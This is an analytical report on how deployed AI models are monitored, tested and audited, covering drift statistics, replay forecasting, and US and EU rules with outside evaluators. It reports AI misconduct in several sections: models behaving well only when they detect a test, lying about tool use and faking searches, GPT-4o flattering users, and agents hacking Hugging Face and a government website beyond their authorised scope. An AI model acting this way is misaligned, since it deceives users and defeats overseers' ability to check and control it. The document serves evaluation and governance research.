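Even when the company supplies an exact version name with each answer, customers have to take it on trust. They can't inspect the model's weights, the system prompt or the filters to confirm it.

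The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven hosting companies. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not apply. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses how many bits it uses to store each number in a model. Using fewer bits can change the output, as on the tomato sorter's chip.

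Abraham and Bucknall argue that tests can feasibly be linked more closely to products, because the host Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents that changes if the contents do. A tester can record the hash and later request exactly the same version. This is an improvement, but a customer who sees only the model's answers still has to trust that the host is running the version it names.

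The zero in the last row partly reflects how demanding that question is. It would be fairer to criticise the companies over the row above, because naming the exact version in a safety report takes almost no effort and eight of the nine hadn't done it.

The scores measure only what companies disclose, so a company that publishes little may still test carefully. One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently.

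### Which changes to disclose

Laws and voluntary codes often require a developer to act after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word in terms of behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific.

Abraham and Bucknall's proposal would require a full new evaluation after a change in capability, such as a large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability. The developer would have to update its documentation after behavioural drift, meaning a measurable change in the answers to a large fixed set of prompts. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool, would require an entry in a public log within a fixed time. The numerical limits in the proposal are only illustrations, and Abraham and Bucknall leave others to decide which behaviours matter.

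The component trigger is the most useful of the three because it requires no measurement. The developer knows when it has edited a system prompt, for example. A log entry could give the date and type of a change without describing how a filter works, which could address a developer's possible objection that a detailed log would help attackers.

The GPT-4o update shows a weakness in the other two triggers. The update may not have changed what the model refused or added any dangerous ability, so it might not have required a new evaluation. The drift trigger would probably have caught it if the fixed prompts had included people asking for opinions on their own bad ideas, but even then OpenAI would only have had to update its documentation. Serious changes in personality should also lead to a new evaluation.

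Outsiders would also need permission to measure drift. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere, which came second in the ranking, does so explicitly. The other five forbid using their models to develop competing products, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who run benchmarks in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

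### A daily test for drift

Suppose the company with the email agent sends the same 500 forbidden requests to its rented model every day and counts the correct refusals. On Monday the model refuses 96% of them, and on Tuesday 93%. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the company divides it by its standard error, using the average refusal rate of 94.5%:

z = (0.96 − 0.93) / √(0.945 × 0.055 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.1

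If the model hadn't changed, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so the fall is statistically significant by the usual standard.

But the company runs this test every day, so at the 5% level it should expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms a month from a model that never changes. Its engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the month's 30 tests. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, which raises the limit for z from 1.96 to about 3.1 and keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%. The higher limit also makes each test less sensitive. If the true refusal rate has fallen by 3 points, the test will detect the drop on about one day in seven, compared with more than half of days at the old limit.

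The company can recover the lost sensitivity by making better use of its data.

| Comparison | z for a fall from 96% to 93% |
|---|---|
| One day with one earlier day | 2.1 |
| The same two days, matched prompt by prompt | 3.3 |
| One day with a long record that establishes the 96% almost exactly | 3.4 |
| One week with the week before | 5.5 |

The second row is for a case in which 18 prompts changed from a correct refusal to a wrong answer and three changed the other way. As with the paired tomato pictures, only the changed answers count, so z = (18 − 3)/√21. The weekly comparison is the most sensitive, but the company might use a faulty model for a week before it gets the result.

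A change in the judge can also look like a change in the model. If the company uses another rented model as the judge to decide which answers count as refusals, that model's developer might update it without notice. The company should therefore keep old answers and have the judge rescore some of them whenever an alarm sounds.

Auditors also have to decide beforehand which measure to use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, want auditors to treat the monitoring of deployed systems as a statistical problem, by estimating the risk that a system breaks a stated limit. They cite the dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica called it discriminatory because its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants, while its developer defended it with a different definition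 of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

A drift test on refusals detects only changes in refusals. The refusal rate could have stayed at 96% throughout the weekend when GPT-4o was flattering users.

### Models that recognise tests

Many AI models can distinguish a test, such as five hundred forbidden requests in a row, from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also had a monitor read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers, looking for remarks about being tested and, separately, for reasoning about how someone would oversee or score the model's work.

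| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| A mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer intends. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

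Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. A model that recognises a competition problem will usually still try to solve it, so the score remains a fair guide to its ability unless it deliberately does badly. Tests of good behaviour are more vulnerable because the model might behave well only when it expects to be checked. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the same warning about its own results.

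The size of the effect depends on which column better reflects how often models recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of scheming tests, recognises 26.8% of them and always behaves well in those. Its rate in the remaining tests is 1%/0.732, or about 1.4%, so the test understates the problem by roughly a quarter. But if the model recognises nearly every test without saying so, as the first column suggests it could, a low rate is almost no evidence of how it behaves in use. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it during a task.

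A failed test is still worth investigating. It is less ambiguous than a pass, although a model might misbehave in an artificial scenario because it treats the scenario as a game.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues studied a test that is much harder to recognise as a test. They take a real conversation between a user and the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. A third model checks the answer for 20 kinds of failure, such as sexual content or false claims about having used a tool. After release, the researchers measure how often the same failures occur in real use and compare the two rates. Three of the researchers had described related work on "production evaluations" in December 2025.

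The replays do resemble real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations.

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. The following rates are failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
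| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive because the rate more than tripled and the replay predicted almost all of the increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as though it had searched for something. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. The replay also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose.

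Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the software they used for the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main suspected difference, but the next forecast will be a better test of that explanation.

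The replay did no better overall than assuming that every failure would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate in eight. Accuracy is more useful in these categories, because developers don't need a forecast that nothing will change. However, a developer can't know before release which rates will change, and so can't know which forecasts to trust.

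The replay predicted changes in failure rates better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Across three releases, the rates of 13 of the failures that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change for 12 of them, and the existing tests did so for 7.

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before they saw the results, which makes the disappointing comparison easier to trust. But after GPT-5.4 came out, they improved the software and replaced their original forecasts. They hadn't yet looked at the data from real use, so the new forecasts were blind, though not strictly pre-release. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* announced that the company had started using the method before releases.

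Replays can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to count. According to Williams and colleagues, an automated search of replayed answers would have found GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before the model reached users. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, identified in hindsight, and the failure was fairly common.

Rare failures can still go undetected. With about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4, the researchers could reliably find a new kind of failure only if it occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 answers. In a service that gives a billion answers a day, a failure just below that rate would occur nearly 29,000 times a day.

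Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things in the world. Letting an unreleased model send real emails would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, so another model has to make up plausible tool responses. In experiments on coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a model that compared simulated sessions with real ones initially mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, among other things, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

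### Whose conversations the replay leaves out

For the ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. It also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, and all traffic from companies that connect their own products to its models.

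These limits are reasonable, but the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. People may well choose a temporary chat for subjects where bad advice does the most harm. The company with the email agent learns little from the ChatGPT forecasts, because OpenAI excluded traffic like the company's. It would have to replay its own customers' emails, with their permission.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to publication. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would fail more often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison between companies, but not for an outside auditor to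 confirm that a failure rate is below a limit.

### What practitioners told NIST

In 2025 CAISI, the centre at NIST that ran the hijacking experiments, asked practitioners what makes AI systems hard to monitor after release. It held one workshop for 33 federal employees, another for 26 invited experts from outside government, and a third for 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six categories.

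| Category | What people monitor | One of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers for comparison are late, expensive or missing |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people use the system and what they get from it | Users ignore surveys, or only unhappy ones reply |
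| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in each case |

The publication, also known as NIST AI 800-4, sets no requirements, tests, thresholds or schedules for developers to follow. NIST's *New Report* presents it as a basis for further research. The anonymous remarks from the workshops are good evidence that practitioners struggle with these problems, but not of how common each problem is. The review of papers also stopped in June 2025, a year before OpenAI published its replay study.

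Participants complained that they had no trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. They wanted limits on how much performance could change before someone had to act, and some were unsure what to do when they found an anomaly.

A company that rents a model can't see how the developer built it or what has changed inside it, and the developer may not know what the company uses it for. Each therefore has only part of the information needed to explain a failure. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent them from combining what they know.

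The incentives also discourage monitoring. Participants said that customers may not want to pay for it and that companies have little reason to report their own incidents. OpenAI did publish a frank account of the GPT-4o update, but only after its users had made the problem public.

Rao and colleagues list how often to test as an open question. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wondered whether to retest on a schedule or after particular events. For a rented model, it seems best to do both. A few hundred fixed prompts cost little to run every day and can catch changes that the developer doesn't announce. A full evaluation is too expensive to run daily, so the company should repeat it when the developer announces a new version, when an alarm from the daily test is confirmed, or when the company gives the model a new task.

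Such a schedule works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Participants pointed out that these are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If OpenAI had released the weights of the flattering version of GPT-4o, it could have published a corrected version on the Monday, but it could not have made anyone switch.

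## Outside evaluation of frontier developers

A developer knows which internal tests its model failed and what it did on the company's own computers before release, but customers usually don't. Governments have begun to require or encourage frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to disclose some of this information and let outsiders check it. Most of the new rules concern whether a developer has a safety plan and follows it, and few deal directly with robustness.

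### What the rules check

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers' safety plans, and Illinois' SB 315 covers audits. Two newer Californian laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate outside evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of pledges that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026.

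The table's entries for SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 315 follow *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

| Rules | Who checks | Against what | How often | What triggers a new check | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer's own safety framework and risk limits | About every six months for the most capable models | A new model, or evidence that undermines the case for its safety | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act's duties are law |
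| California SB 53 | The developer | Its own published framework | Yearly review of the framework | A new or substantially modified model | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Verifiers approved by the state | The verifier's documented methods | No check required | A company's request | No |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, who must register by 2029 | Not specified | No check required | None | On auditors only |
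| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Catastrophic-risk assessments | Yearly from 2028 | None reported | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Its own published safety plan | Yearly review of the plan | A new or substantially modified model | Yes, from 2027 |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | The company's safety controls | No interval reported | None reported | No |

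The EU Code comes closest to requiring robustness itself. Its signatories promise safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and hostile retraining. They also promise to use outside evaluators, unless the model is very similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. But the Code sets no maximum attack success rate, so each developer decides how robust its safeguards need to be.

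SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain in it how it judges whether its safeguards work. A developer that promised only to run one public list of jailbreaks before each release, and did so, would have followed its framework even if every new jailbreak worked. New York's law, which resembles SB 53 after late amendments, has the same weakness. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

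Illinois adds a requirement for an outside auditor, who must be competent and financially independent of the developer. SB 813 provides for approved verifiers but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Connecticut began a similar pilot in May 2026 with up to five verifiers. A company that passes verification there gets some evidentiary advantage if it is sued.

The American laws on frontier models concentrate on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An email agent paying a stranger's invoice or a speech recogniser misunderstanding Austrians would fall far below that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues object that this leaves out most of the harm AI is already doing. They report that a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government act only on an "imminent" risk of roughly the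 size SB 53 describes.

Congress may replace parts of this patchwork. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft from June would set the same interval, have CAISI license the verifiers, and override some state laws on AI.

### Why testing at release stopped being enough

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then admitted to similar incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", a figure no court has yet examined.

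OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision is evidence that a developer's own tests can stop even an announced release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Outside evaluators usually received a model shortly before the public did, when the developer's staff may already have been using versions of it for months. The danger also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company monitors every place the model runs. Apollo Research wants to sell or supply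 embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is correct.

### Who already tests frontier models

CAISI and UK AISI test models by agreement with developers, often before release, and can't order a company to withhold a model. Their joint work on agent hijacking is a good example of what they add, because their new attacks exposed a weakness that published attacks had largely missed.

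Private evaluators do similar work, and some also review a developer's arguments. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the non-profit METR, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the section, so it published one review of the text it had originally received and another that took account of the planned changes. METR (2026) advised readers to rely on the review of the original text. Other evaluators should copy this practice, because if METR had published only the second review, nobody outside would have known how weak the first version of the section was. However, the reviews came out in May, about three months after Claude Opus 4.6, the model they mainly concerned,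 so they could influence Anthropic's next report but not that release.

After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days but ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

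### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. In the Accord, which followed later that month, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That is a much weaker promise, because a company could keep it by hiring someone to read a report.

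The first dispute was about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications if it has worked with them before. It keeps a right to approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether there were major redactions.

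Companies have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, since an evaluator who sees how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. But the same details can be what makes a model dangerous, so a company allowed to remove trade secrets can use that right to remove unfavorable findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but it needs a deadline so that the company can't take as long as it likes.

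Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's programme had a worse start. In October the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* gives both accounts. Outsiders can't tell which is right, but either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

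On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The terms in the table come from ITPro, Mother Jones, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
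| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves in advance what it can see |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that inspect a model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

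This is far more scrutiny than OpenAI accepted in the summer, when three investigators had six days, or at most 18 working days in total. Apollo Research's team alone will have about 500 working days.

It is still not what Altman promised. An employee can read the company's internal messages and ask a colleague why a monitor was switched off. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Under that rule, an employee is unlikely to report anything awkward.

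OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It may do so, and a pilot can reasonably start small. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a fair assessment of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but says that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise and appears to be retreating from it.

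Apollo Research did secure one valuable right, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Readers of the eventual report should at least learn whether OpenAI did so often.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Kalkar and colleagues discuss how to turn such arrangements into a permanent system of independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that would check whether an AI system meets stated criteria.

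Developers who choose and pay their own verifiers can keep looking until one gives a favorable report. Before 2008, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. If each verifier independently has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, a developer that can consult five and publish only the best result has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting a clean report despite the fault.

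Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law should make companies pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would then choose the verifier and pay for completed work, whatever the result. American drug companies similarly pay fees towards the FDA's reviews. The developer could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest but couldn't pick a lenient one. This would prevent the shopping around in the example only if the law also stopped companies from suppressing results.

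They would also bar verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they examine, a rule borrowed from financial auditing. By that standard, Goodfire is not an independent verifier of OpenAI, because part of its job is to debug OpenAI's training runs. The work may well be useful, but Goodfire would be judging models it had helped to improve. Accenture would also have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and advising it.

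### Access, scope and expiry

Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing begins, the verifier write a plan naming the exact version to be tested, the question to be answered and the evidence needed. If the developer refused to supply something, it would have to offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would decide. In outside evaluations of OpenAI, the company itself has the final say on much of this.

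A verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This option is essential because a developer could otherwise improve its chances of passing by withholding the worst data. Srivastava's framework similarly forbids treating an unresolved question as a sign of safety.

Each finding would apply only to the version, purpose and conditions that the verifier examined, so it would not cover the next version. This is a problem for yearly audits because leading developers release a model about every two months, according to a tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite. At that rate, about five more models would appear between one yearly audit and the next, and about two between audits six months apart.

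An audit of a developer's procedures can stay valid for longer than a test of its models, since a company doesn't usually change how it monitors its agents with each release. It would make sense to audit procedures on a fixed schedule and to test models again after every significant update or incident. The Illinois law, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, sets a fixed schedule but doesn't require new tests after updates or incidents.

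### Who checks the verifiers

California will let its Government Operations Agency approve verifiers, which must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues want each approval to cover only particular kinds of work, so that skill in evaluating classroom tutors doesn't qualify a firm to certify defences against hackers. They also want the approving body to inspect a sample of finished evaluations, much as the American accounting regulator inspects audits.

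Most of what such a body would need doesn't exist. AI evaluators have no recognised qualification, and many people with the right skills have worked for frontier developers or belong to the same social and professional networks. A draft standard, ISO/IEC 42007 (ISO/IEC, 2026), covers how to design assessment schemes for AI systems, but its public comment period in Germany ended only on 3 November.

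Britain has tried to develop the market first. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies that offered AI assurance in the UK and valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024. The department estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. But independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market, and the government that published the roadmap has since left office. The size of the market is also weak evidence of the quality of the assurance, since credit rating agencies had many customers in 2007, just before the financial crisis.

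BSI's three schemes, launched on 14 October 2026, are examples of what a buyer can get today. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them in detail.

| Scheme | What BSI assesses | What the result doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Documents, quality management and, where relevant, data and model capabilities, following the AI Act's procedure | Legal conformity, until BSI is officially designated for this work |
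| Applications built on language models | The finished product's accuracy, consistency, relevance and toxicity | Legal conformity, or the safety of the underlying model elsewhere |
| Risk management for one product | How well the maker finds and controls risks, based on NIST and ISO/IEC guidance | Legal conformity, or a measured level of performance |

The scheme for language-model applications is the closest of the three to a robustness test. BSI sensibly tests the whole product, including the customer's data and safeguards. But the listed measures describe ordinary performance, so a buyer who cares about hijacking should ask whether BSI attacked the product, and how. The risk-management scheme leads to a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust, which some customers will probably take to mean that the product itself passed a test.

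### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for voluntary evaluation is that it can start quickly. METR's access to Anthropic began about a month after Amodei's promise, while the audits in Illinois don't start until 2028. Developers and evaluators can also change the terms as they learn. A law written in 2024, by contrast, might have required a good score on a hijacking test that nearly every model now passes.

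Voluntary certificates could also let careful companies charge more, if buyers trusted the certificates. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI market to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for a good one. It cites a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% thought that companies with more responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

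However, Papakonstantinou and colleagues also give a good argument for making audits mandatory. As long as disclosure is optional, honest companies are at a financial disadvantage, because publishing a model's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to people who want to sue. If every large developer had to undergo the same audit, honest companies would lose much less by disclosing.

A voluntary promise can also shrink, as Altman's did, and the developer with the most to hide can decline to make one. These seem to be decisive reasons for the law to guarantee the basic conditions of an audit, which are that outsiders get access, that the developer doesn't choose them, and that they can publish what they find. The law should leave the choice of tests to a body that can replace them within months, so that compulsory audits don't have to depend on outdated ones.

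### Whether the science is ready

Some researchers doubt that anyone can yet certify a frontier model. Models can recognise many tests as tests, attackers improve, and nobody has a reliable way to assess large groups of agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, wrote after the Hugging Face inquiry that the field lacked "good approaches" for overseeing agents that work together. A certificate based on weak methods could be worse than none, because people would rely on it.

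Kalkar and colleagues accept much of this. They want standards bodies to separate the questions evaluators can already answer from those they can't, and to add requirements as methods improve. They treat a finding as evidence and leave a regulator or court to decide what to do about it. That helps, although a busy official or customer may still treat a favourable finding as a verdict.

Much useful auditing doesn't need new science. An auditor with access can check whether the version in the safety report is the one being sold, whether the monitoring covers everywhere agents run, and whether staff reported a failed test to the people who approved the release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific claims by the developer. A claim like "we review every alert within a day" is much easier to check than a claim that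 a model is safe.

When claims are harder to verify, it is at least possible to measure how accurate the evaluators are. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip test cases into their analysts' normal work, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI evaluators. Suppose evaluators examined 20 models with a planted fault and 20 without. If they found the fault in 15 of the first group and raised a false alarm on one of the second, a clean report would be 3.8 times as likely for a model without the fault as for one with it (95% against 25%).

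Twenty faulty models is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 51% to 91%. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, a clean report could lower the odds that a model is faulty by a factor of about 2 to 11. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. But even a rough figure would help a regulator decide how much weight to give a clean report, and developers could supply the faulty models now.
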